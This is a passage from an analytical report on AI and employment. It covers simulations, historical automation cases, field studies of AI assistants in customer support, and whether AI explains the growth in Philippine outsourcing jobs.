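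In Fofanah's model, firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, human or AI, and choose the human if the costs are equal. They add a position when they expect it to pay for itself, and replace an employee with an AI if the saving over 12 periods is greater than the cost of firing. Wages never change, and in the main version AI costs 70% of a human wage. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with and without AI and compared the results.

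| Price elasticity of demand | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Change in people employed | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | −21.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | −12.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every row. When demand is elastic, firms create enough new positions for the AI systems without displacing many people, but when it is less elastic, AI systems take more of the positions that people would otherwise have filled. Human employment does not rise in any row, though in the last row the loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

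Unexpectedly, employment falls more when AI costs as much as a person than when it costs 70% as much, with 27.7 fewer people in jobs compared with 12.2. At the higher price, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, but AI does not encourage them to expand, and it still fills many of the openings because it applies continuously. All of the loss comes through hiring, so a count of layoffs would miss it.

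The toy model gives a similar result for the effect of demand. When AI costs 70% of a human wage, each piece of work it takes over saves only 30% of the cost, so the elasticity has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, before employment can rise. The losses in Fofanah's simulation nearly vanish at an elasticity of 4. But that elasticity is for a single firm, which can win customers from its rivals as a single country can, so the two bottom rows are probably too optimistic for call centres or software as a whole.

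The simulation cannot show whether a rise in employment would be short. Each AI in it has a fixed ability and fills a whole job, so the simulation leaves out the centaur phase, in which engineers become more productive with the help of AI. Wages also cannot fall to keep people in work. Fofanah writes that the numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any real market.

### Mill workers, steelworkers and bank tellers

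The best historical evidence for a rise followed by a fall comes from *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), a study of American cotton, steel and cars. In manufacturing, jobs and productivity grew together "for a century or more" before higher productivity began to reduce employment. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition explains some of the losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

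Bessen's explanation starts from an idea of the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people find new uses for it. Builders use it instead of brick, and towns pave roads with it. Similarly, people buy a first set of clothes even at a high price but want cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. A price cut makes many new uses worthwhile while a product is expensive, but few once it is cheap, because most of the worthwhile uses already exist. So the elasticity of demand falls as the price falls, and at some point it drops below one.

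In cotton and steel, people kept doing part of the work, and jobs disappeared because buyers had nearly all the cloth and steel they wanted. Amodei instead expects jobs to disappear because people will have no part of the work left to do, however much software buyers want. Bessen's three industries therefore support the prediction that jobs will rise and then fall, but they do not show that machines will take over the last tenth of a job.

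Output per worker in American cotton mills grew by about 3% a year between 1820 and 1900. At that rate, it would take about 40 years to cut the price by 70%, the point at which employment peaks in the toy model. AI may cut the cost of software by that much in a few years. Bessen argues that faster progress does not by itself destroy jobs, and that it adds them faster as long as demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. But faster progress also ends the elastic period sooner. Buyers also need time to think of new uses, so part of the extra demand could arrive after employers have cut staff.

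Bank tellers are the other popular example. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that supports technological innovation, introduced an interview with Bessen by saying that new technology has "always" expanded the workforce in banking, textiles and steel. Bessen's own figures show that this is wrong for textiles and steel.

Cash machines spread through the United States from the 1970s and took over the routine job of handing out money. Bessen wrote in a 2015 article for the International Monetary Fund that the average urban bank branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together these figures imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, a small drop given how much of their work the machines did.

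In an article on Amodei's change of tone, Lichtenberg reports that teller employment later fell sharply as activity moved away from branches, and counts this as a delayed effect of the cash machine. Online and mobile banking seem a more likely cause, because a customer who pays bills by phone has no reason to visit a branch. If so, one technology took over part of the teller's job and another removed most of what was left. That resembles Amodei's account of gaps closing one after another, although here it took several decades.

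Even a long rise in employment does not protect the people who had the old jobs. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) points out that the mechanised loom ruined many thousands of hand weavers in the early nineteenth century, when wages and employment in their trade fell sharply. Factory weaving was growing at the same time, and Bessen's mill figures include only the workers who gained.

### How much of the work people will keep

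Narayanan and Kapoor would answer Amodei that people will go on deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. In the toy model, this limits AI's share of the work. With an elasticity of 1.5, people need to keep at least 6% of the work for employment to stay above its starting level, and 1% would be far too little.

AI's errors are one reason to expect people to keep a substantial share of the work. Tawil notes that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check everything it produces, because they do not know where the errors are. But checking takes less time than writing, and only the checking time counts toward the human share. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, employment in the toy model settles at 1.21. If better tools cut that to a fiftieth, employment settles at about 0.49, even though a person still checks everything and the rule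 about human responsibility has not changed.

Anthropic's staff provide an early example of both tendencies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were also putting more weight on judgement and autonomy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

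However, the employees built tools to show them what the agents were doing and to monitor the work in progress, rather than reading for half the week. These tools let each person supervise more agents, which reduces the human share of the work that the bottleneck had preserved. Anthropic's employees also know the technology unusually well, and the company has a product to promote, so other employers may see much less of either effect.

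The argument from responsibility is weaker for customer service, because a wrong answer about a parcel does less harm than a fault in a bank's payment system, and companies can refund customers for the occasional mistake. Another argument for keeping people is that customers prefer to talk to a human. Amodei is less sure about this than elsewhere, but he notes that companies already use AI widely for customer service and doubts that the preference for people will save enough jobs.

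Tawil finds two main disputes in the wider debate about AI and work: how quickly AI will improve and employers adopt it, and how strongly new demand will create jobs. In the toy model, these are the speed at which AI's share grows and the price elasticity of demand. Amodei could largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on both. Both sides expect AI to write nearly all code and accept that demand for engineers can rise while people still do an important part of the job. They disagree about whether the share of work left to people will settle at a level that still needs many engineers or keep shrinking with every new model.

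How long any rise lasts depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do. A government could require a qualified person to understand and sign off on critical software, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and the number of jobs this saved would depend on how much work signing off involved. Companies can use AI to do more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people, according to Amodei's essay. He expects competition to produce both in the end, and hopes that steering companies towards doing more will at least buy time.

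## What AI does to call-centre and back-office work

Customer service chats leave a record of who answered, how long it took and whether the customer came back, so researchers can compare agents who have an AI tool with agents who do not. The strongest evidence is on AI that assists agents. Evidence on full automation is newer, and much of it comes from companies that sell the technology.

### A study of 5,000 support agents

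The 15% gain in the earlier worked example comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. The agents helped small business owners in the United States with questions about payroll, taxes or access to their accounts. About 80% of them worked in the Philippines, some for outsourcing firms. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

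The company introduced the AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Members of the same team got it in different months because each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two trainers ran the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it, allowing for the improvement that comes with experience.

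With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, up from an average of about two. They finished each chat about 9% faster and handled more chats at once. They solved the same share of problems as before, and customers were just as satisfied. Managers decided who trained first, which could have distorted the comparison if they favoured certain agents. But the gains were similar in a small earlier pilot in which the company chose agents at random.

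The tool's effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth showed no gain. New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

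Customers also treated agents better. The share of chats in which they asked to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% before the tool arrived. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less sure of this result. A person leaves only once, so they could not compare the same agent before and after getting the tool, and managers may have given it to people who seemed likely to stay.

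### How the tool passes on skilled agents' habits

The developers trained the assistant on many past conversations, labelled with how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. They also marked which agents were top performers, so the model could learn what good agents do that others do not. For example, good agents ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which takes longer at first but saves time otherwise spent on wrong solutions. A model can pick up such habits from examples, even though few agents could write them down as rules.

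During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38% of them on average. The 20% of agents who followed them least in their first month still became 10% more productive, while the 20% who followed them most gained close to 25%.

Several results suggest that the tool spread good practice as well as saving typing. After the rollout, less skilled agents changed their wording more than skilled ones did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the software failed for a few hours, agents who had used it for three months still worked faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Such failures were rare, so this estimate is imprecise.

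The mechanism also explains why the best agents gained so little, since the tool was suggesting methods they already used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. That could make later versions of the tool worse, because they would be trained on the same agents' chats.

A tool like this could favour lower-paid staff abroad for two reasons. First, a centre full of beginners becomes more attractive if they reach full speed in two months. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and replacing each one costs $10,000 to $20,000. Second, the tool improved agents' written English. The researchers scored agents' messages for clarity and for how closely they resembled a native speaker's English, and the tool raised both scores, more so in the Philippines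 than in the United States.

This supports the first half of Harrington's argument, that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders. The study doesn't test the second half, that clients then move work abroad, because nearly all the agents were already abroad. The agents' language also improved from an already high level, with typical scores of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 before the tool. American beginners can use the same software, so it favours offshore centres only if it narrows the quality gap while the pay gap stays wide.

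### What the study leaves open

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. They had no data on wages, total staffing or the kind of people the company hired afterwards, so they could not tell whether it cut hours. They expect demand for labour to fall unless better service leads customers to ask more questions, which the study did not measure.

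It also has no information on prices, so it doesn't show how much of the saving was passed on to the company by the outsourcing firms that employed some of the agents. Managers believed that bonuses had gone up, so some of the gain may have reached the agents. But the managers also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, so higher pay might not have lasted.

The main problem with using the 15% figure today is the age of the technology. The company introduced the tool about two years before ChatGPT came out, and it could only suggest text to a person. Current systems can look up an order, issue a refund and close the case. Better models might help agents more than the 2020 tool did, or leave them with fewer cases to handle. A study of one early assistant at one company cannot show which effect is larger.

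### Smaller gains at Alibaba

A later experiment found much smaller gains. In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 agents with under a year's experience, who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on its shopping site Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster but finished the whole chat only 1.1% faster. Customers rated them slightly higher, but the share who came back within three days with the same problem, normally 38%, did not change.

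One reason for the small effect is that agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool shortened chats by about 4%, which is still far below the first study's result. The agents also had less to learn from the assistant, because Taobao's chats averaged under eight minutes and followed standard procedures, and the agents already had a searchable library of replies. Agents sometimes had to wait for a seller to approve a solution, and the tool could not speed that up. On this evidence, 15% looks more typical of complicated technical support than of call centres in general.

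Weaker agents benefited most in both studies. At Alibaba, the top fifth of agents received lower ratings and more repeat contacts when they had the assistant. These top agents often dealt with several customers at once, and with the assistant they stayed away from each chat for longer.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions made agents faster and customers friendlier on average, but worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down.

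### How many contacts AI resolves alone

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI system that chatted with customers directly. For 17 days, 302 agents supervised the AI on simple chats and answered the rest themselves, while 345 agents worked without it. An algorithm monitored the AI's chats and passed one to the supervising agent when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem the AI could not solve. Agents could also step in unprompted.

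Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that the AI finished 35% of its chats with no human help. But only 5.8% of all chats were simple enough for it to attempt, so it could resolve about 2% of all chats alone. An older, rule-based chatbot had already handled some of the easiest requests, so that share is lower than it would be at a company without one.

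Chats that AI finished alone took about 65% less time than similar chats with a human agent, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. But customers rated them 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's way of communicating. This fits Shestakofsky's view of why some companies will keep people, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether unhappy customers bought less afterwards.

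The share has since grown at some companies. Airbnb said its assistant resolved about a third of customer issues without a person in the last quarter of 2025 and over 40% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CXM's *Airbnb Claims "Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel"*. Customer Experience Dive reported from the company's results that the share reached nearly 45% in the second quarter. That is a share of only the inquiries that begin with the assistant, so the share of all contacts is probably lower. Fortune reported the same figure without this qualification.

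If AI did resolve 45% of all contacts, the total number of contacts would have to grow by 82% for human agents to handle as many as before. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, also pointed to a 10% annual fall in support cost per booking. Revenue rose by 18% over the same period. If bookings grew by more than 11%, the total support cost still went up.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff at the digital bank Nubank, describes randomised tests of AI systems for five kinds of customer request. For questions about card deliveries, a new version of the AI system raised the share of cases that needed no human by 29 percentage points over earlier versions. Its satisfaction score was 10 points below that of expert human agents, and the gap was wider for customers in debt.

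The Nubank staff also point out that a company can raise its AI's satisfaction score by sending difficult or angry customers straight to a person, but this lowers the share of cases that the AI resolves. A high automation rate therefore means little without a quality score from the same cases.

The highest recent figure comes from Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. Its chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, says that AI already does up to 90% of the company's own customer service (Tutova, 2026, in Fortune). Zendesk is betting on prices that depend on results, so it gains if buyers believe that AI can finish most cases. The 90% is also a best case rather than an average.

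"Resolved" is loosely defined in all these figures. On Taobao, 43% of chats, including those handled by human agents, led to another contact about the same problem within a week. A company that counts a conversation as resolved whenever it isn't handed to a human agent will include customers who gave up or tried again later.

### Job cuts and rehiring

The best-known cut was at the business-software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 in eight months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. The cut amounted to 44% of support staff and about 5% of the whole workforce. Benioff credited Agentforce, the company's own AI product, which had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations.

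Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, so a large cut in its own support team is good advertising. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* quotes Benioff describing the change as "rebalancing headcount". That phrase doesn't make clear how many of the 4,000 lost their jobs rather than moving to other teams. His account shows that a large company was willing to run support with far fewer people. It is weaker evidence that AI made all of those jobs unnecessary, since companies also cut staff for other reasons.

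Some job cuts may not last. In February 2026 Gartner predicted that half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. That could come true even if the companies rehire only a few of the agents they cut.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. At the companies in the second group, output and output per worker had risen together, so employment held steady. The survey does not show whether customers made more contact because service improved or because the business was growing anyway.

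Employment looks less stable when departures are counted as well as layoffs. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% of leaders had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by early 2027, but 63% were shrinking their frontline teams by not replacing people who leave. High turnover makes this easy. If 60% of agents leave in a year, a centre that stops hiring loses a fifth of its staff in about four months.

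### The cases left for people

Companies automate simple cases first, so AI's share of cases overstates its share of the work. Suppose a centre receives 100 cases, of which 60 are simple and take an agent 5 minutes each, and 40 are complex and take 20 minutes each. If AI resolves 45 of the simple cases, it handles 45% of all cases but only about 20% of the work, measured in agent time.

| | Before AI | After AI resolves 45 cases |
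|---|---|---|
| Simple cases for agents | 60 | 15 |
| Complex cases for agents | 40 | 40 |
| Agents' total time (minutes) | 1,100 | 875 |
| Average time per case (minutes) | 11 | 16 |

The agents have 45% fewer cases but only 20% less work. Contacts would have to grow by 26% to keep them all busy, which is much more attainable than the 82% needed if work had fallen as much as cases. These numbers are invented, but Concentrix reports that its remaining conversations are getting longer, which fits the pattern.

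Failed attempts by AI offset some of the work it saves. In the Alibaba experiment, chats that the AI handed to a person because it could not solve the problem lasted 19% longer than similar chats that a person handled throughout, though customers were equally satisfied. Chats that the algorithm handed over because the customer was frustrated lasted 41% longer, and customers rated them 0.93 points lower and returned more often with the same problem. Agents wrote fewer messages in these chats and replied more slowly. Wang and colleagues think the agents put in less effort because they saw little chance of winning the customer back. Agents who stepped in before the algorithm raised an alarm did better.

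The remaining job therefore needs different skills. An agent has to solve unusual problems, judge when an AI conversation is going wrong, and calm people who have already wasted time with the AI. Agents who supervise the AI full-time would probably notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and might lose touch with ordinary problems. Alibaba's agents supervised the AI and also handled chats without it. Those chats became slightly faster and earned higher ratings, because the agents had more attention to give them. Gartner found that 85% of service leaders are widening what human agents do.

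Removing simple cases also makes it harder to train beginners, who used to learn on them. An AI assistant could fill part of the gap. In the software company's support centres, the tool saved about 14% of the time spent on fairly uncommon problems, its largest saving, and 10% on the most routine ones. But it did not make the most experienced agents more productive. If AI takes the simple cases and companies keep mainly experienced people for the rest, the average gain from assistance will probably fall below 15%. Offshore centres would also benefit less from being able to train beginners quickly.

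### Back-office work

The experiments at Alibaba and the software company measured live customer chats, so they are a poor guide to data entry, claims processing and invoicing. For those tasks, the case is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Much back-office work looks easier to automate than a conversation. Software can compare an invoice with the purchase order, or a typed entry with the original form, so a company can often tell whether the AI got it right. Amodei's argument that AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers applies well here. No customer is waiting for a reply either, so the company doesn't have to worry about lower customer ratings. Exceptions are harder, such as a claim with missing documents or a bill that the customer disputes. A wrong payment can cost more than a badly handled chat, and an insurer has to be able to explain why it refused a claim.

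Lower prices are also unlikely to bring in much new work. A company issues invoices when it sells something, and cheaper processing will not make it issue more. Higher productivity would therefore mostly cut jobs, except in a country that wins work from other countries.

Interviewing job applicants is closer to back-office work, though it still involves talking to people. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested AI voice systems that did these interviews. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started the job and stayed in it, and they were as productive as other recruits. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI collecting relevant information more reliably than human interviewers, who vary in what they ask. The same advantage could apply wherever many clerks repeat one procedure, including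 claims and data entry. But the reported gains concern the people the firm hired, and don't show how many recruiters it still needs.

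## Whether AI explains the growth in outsourcing jobs

Experiments inside single companies cannot show whether an industry employs more people once its service gets cheaper, so both sides of the argument cite national headcounts. They rely especially on those of the Philippines, where outsourcing firms have added workers every year since AI assistants appeared. Slok counts this growth as evidence that cheaper service creates jobs. But most of the numbers come from the industry's trade association, and much besides AI changed in those years.

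### Who the Philippine total includes

The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) publishes the industry's headcount and revenue each year. Its *Industry Overview* (2026) puts the 2025 workforce at 1.89 million and revenue at $40.3 billion. Jack Madrid, then the association's president, had given nearly the same figures in January in Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026).

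The Philippine call-centre segment had 1.68 million workers in 2025, about 60,000 more than a year earlier, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Not all of them talk to customers, because the segment also includes accounting, human resources and content moderation for foreign clients. Journalists and investors often put the number of Filipino call-centre workers at 2 million, but that figure fits the whole IT-BPM industry, which also employs programmers, medical coders and animators.

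Haidee Enriquez, who heads the call-centre association, said the growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement". The growth does show that AI has not shrunk the industry so far. Judging whether AI helped requires an estimate of what employment would have been without it (a *counterfactual*). Growth of 3.7% would mean that AI held employment back if the industry would otherwise have grown by 8%, but that AI raised employment if the industry would otherwise not have grown. The economist J.C. Punongbayan says in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that firms can cut some positions while they add others, and total employment doesn't show either change.

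In the call-centre association's survey, executives ranked more work from existing clients as the main source of growth in 2025, followed by new clients, then AI and automation. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that industry leaders credit AI with part of the growth, but they sell the service and have reason to present it as modern.

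### Growth that began before ChatGPT

In the association's older figures, from *Overview The Philippine IT BPM Industry* (2023), the industry grew from 527,000 workers in 2010 to 1.44 million in 2021, or almost 10% a year, without generative AI. Slok's period starts in 2016. The industry added about 740,000 workers between then and 2025, and more than half of them, 420,000, had arrived by the end of 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

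| Year | Workers (millions) | Growth | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.30 | 5.8% | 26.3 | $20,200 |
| 2020 | 1.32 | 1.9% | 26.5 | $20,000 |
| 2021 | 1.44 | 9.1% | 29.5 | $20,400 |
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8.4% | 32.5 | $20,700 |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8.3% | 35.5 | $20,900 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7.1% | 38.0 | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 1.89 | 3.7% | 40.3 | $21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 2.6% | 42.3 | $21,800 |

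*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) dates the slowdown in hiring to the arrival of generative AI, but the yearly figures fit that only loosely. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, employment grew about as fast as in 2022. Growth fell sharply in 2025, to roughly the 4% a year seen between 2016 and 2019. The forecast for 2026 is lower than that, but higher than growth in 2017.

One way to estimate AI's effect on outsourcing jobs is to extend an earlier employment trend and compare it with actual employment. The result depends almost entirely on which years the trend includes.

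| Trend extended from 2022 | Growth a year | Predicted workers in 2025 | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 5.4% | 1.84 million | +50,000 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 6.5% | 1.90 million | −10,000 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 8.9% | 2.03 million | −140,000 |

If the comparison starts in 2016, the industry has done slightly better since ChatGPT than before, but if it starts in 2020, the industry is 140,000 jobs short. Either starting year can be chosen honestly, though the last row is the least convincing of the three because it begins in the worst pandemic year and so treats the recovery as normal growth.

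### What unemployment can and cannot show

The fall in Philippine unemployment since 2021, which Slok also cites as evidence, mostly has other causes. Labour force survey averages from the Philippine Department of Trade and Industry (2025) imply a fall from 7.8% in 2021 to 3.8% in 2024, or roughly 2 million people. IT-BPM firms added some 370,000 workers over the same years, so even if all of them had been unemployed, the industry would account for less than a fifth of the fall. Blaming AI for the rise to about 5% since then would be just as wrong.

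South African firms added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, the best result since 2018, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*. But national unemployment still rose to 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, because more people had started looking for work than the economy could absorb.

### Official counts are much smaller

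The government's closest measure of the industry is the Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry, according to the Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025). The Philippine Statistics Authority's 2019 survey gives a far lower headcount of 764,053 IT-BPM employees, of whom 462,961 worked in customer relationship management, the official category nearest to call centres.

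The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* gives the industry's total pay and average pay per employee. Dividing total pay by average pay yields about 764,000 employees in 2020 and 849,000 in 2021. Employment then rose by only 0.7% in 2022, while the number of businesses fell by 7.3%, according to The Manila Times's (2025) report on that year's survey.

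| Year | Association's count | Official survey | Official count as a share of the association's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.30 million | 764,000 | 59% |
| 2020 | 1.32 million | 764,000 | 58% |
| 2021 | 1.44 million | 849,000 | 59% |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | 855,000 | 54% |

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Statisticians may class staff at a foreign bank's own support centre in Manila under banking. The industry calls such offices *global capability centres*, and the association counts 270,000 people in them, too few to explain the whole gap of nearly 600,000. Revenue has a similar gap. The official figure for 2021, 848 billion pesos, was about $17 billion at that year's exchange rate, or 58% of the association's $29.5 billion. Revenue per worker is therefore about $20,000 in both sources. They seem to cover the same kind of firm, but the association includes many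 more of them.

The association's number also looks high compared with the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2022 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry*, which counts 1.36 million workers in all administrative and support services, including travel agencies, rental firms and employment agencies as well as call centres. If the call-centre segment made up 89% of IT-BPM jobs in 2022, as it does now, the association's figure for that segment alone would have been 1.40 million.

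The gap between the two counts changed in 2022, so it affects trends as well as levels. The association reported 121,000 more workers that year, a rise of 8.4% (*DICT initiatives for the IT-BPM industry contributed to sector's growth*), while the official survey implies about 6,000 more. The growth rates differ by almost eight percentage points, which is more than anyone could reasonably expect AI to add or remove in a year, and this was before generative AI could have had any effect. The official survey is also slow to appear. Newspapers reported its 2022 results in January 2025, so it gives little help on the later years, which matter most.

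### The lower target for 2028

In September 2022 the association planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028, 1.1 million more than at the start of the plan, as The Philippine Star's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022) reported. Its revenue target was $59 billion. In July 2026 it lowered both targets, and it now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue (IBPAP, 2026). At the bottom of the range, employment would fall slightly from its 2025 level while revenue rose, as Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) highlights.

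BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) gives AI and foreign competition as the reasons for the cut. Madrid's explanation at the July briefing was broader. According to *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測* (2026), in the Chinese-language Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报, he named AI, competition and slower decisions by buyers as risks, and the low scenario assumes weak policy, a shortage of skilled staff, poor infrastructure and red tape.

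Punongbayan also doubts that the cut shows an AI shock, because the old target had become implausible. Reaching 2.5 million jobs from today's level would take growth of 9.6% a year, while reaching 2.14 million would take about 4%, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reports an earlier cut, when the association reduced expected job growth for 2020 to 2022 from 8% a year to between 3% and 7%, citing slow growth in the global market. Employment reached 1.57 million in 2022, the top of the reduced range.

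Madrid describes the new outlook as a shift "from capacity to capability", meaning that the industry should judge itself by the value each worker produces rather than its headcount.

| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2028 target set in 2022 | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028 best case, set in 2026 | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
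| 2028 slow case, set in 2026 | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

The association cut its best-case figures for jobs and revenue in 2028 by the same 14%, so it still expects the same revenue per worker. *さらなるサービス高度化を狙うフィリピンIT-BPM産業の成長戦略* (柏原 2026), a brief from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, traces the emphasis on higher-priced services to the plan of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and names the supply of trained people as the main constraint. Revenue per worker grew by about 1% a year from 2021 to 2025 and now has to grow by more than 3% a year to reach the 2028 figure.

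Some of the increase could come from moving workers into jobs that bring in more revenue. Capability centres earn $32,300 per worker, and the call-centre segment earns $20,100. But if pay and prices within each kind of work stayed the same, the industry would have to move about 360,000 people from call-centre jobs to capability centres, which employ only 270,000 people today. Madrid told the July briefing that there are about 200 capability centres and that ten more open each year. Most of the increase would have to come from higher prices or more output per worker.

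Revenue per worker is a poor measure of AI's effect because it depends on price as well as output. In the earlier worked example, output per worker rises by 15% and the price falls by 8.4%, so revenue per worker rises by only about 5%. If a supplier passed the whole gain on to clients, its revenue per worker would not rise. The 2% increase in 2025 could therefore reflect a productivity gain that went mostly to clients, or ordinary inflation in contract rates with no productivity gain.

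The association's figures for 2026 are still forecasts. It had planned for 1.97 million workers and about $42 billion in revenue, according to *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (Ayeng, 2026). It now expects 1.94 million workers, 30,000 fewer than planned, and about the same revenue, $42.3 billion. For 2027 it predicts 1.99 million workers and $45 billion, according to *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (菲律宾商报, 2026). In that article, Madrid said that revenue growing faster than staff was a sign of AI's benefits and might mean that firms need fewer people. Madrid gave a purely hypothetical example in which 70 workers do the work of 100.

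### Losses that a headcount can miss

A national headcount could look healthy even while some workers were losing work. Philippine law lets employers suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, which the industry calls "floating status", so a firm's records may include people who have no work. Ammachchi reports that Wipro, an Indian outsourcer, put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status late in 2025, officially for poor performance, and that the American company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500 after a client ended its contract. Neither case is clearly about AI, and more than a dozen foreign firms expanded in the country over the same year, including Concentrix, which announced a site for 4,000 people.

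High staff turnover also hides changes. About 40% of call-centre workers leave each year, compared with 10 to 15% in capability centres, according to Malaya's *IBPAP to reset targets*. At that rate, the call-centre segment loses about 660,000 people a year, so it had to hire about 720,000 to grow by 60,000 in 2025. If firms had hired 8% fewer people, that growth would have disappeared without any layoffs.

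A column in The Manila Times describes a worker it calls Jose, who spent over a decade at a large outsourcing firm that automated its performance reports from about 2022. The firm stopped hiring from outside, moved people between departments and eventually cut half of Jose's department, recording the losses as redundancies. Jose said no company writes "due to AI" on the form it files with the labour department, so official records would not show the cause. This is one anonymous account, and it describes back-office reporting, not customer service, but it explains why a lack of recorded AI layoffs is weak evidence that there are none.

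The same column summarises a 2025 working paper by International Monetary Fund researchers, who estimated *AI exposure*, or how much of the work current AI could do or speed up, for each Philippine occupation. Outsourcing, especially call centres, had the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement, and the most exposed workers were women in fairly well-paid service jobs. The researchers also found that firms which adopt automation have tended to hire workers rather than lay them off.

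These two findings are compatible. Exposure measures what the technology could do, so it can show where job losses might occur but not whether they have occurred. The finding about hiring doesn't establish that AI caused it, because growing firms are more likely to invest in new tools and would probably have hired anyway.

### Work that came from other countries

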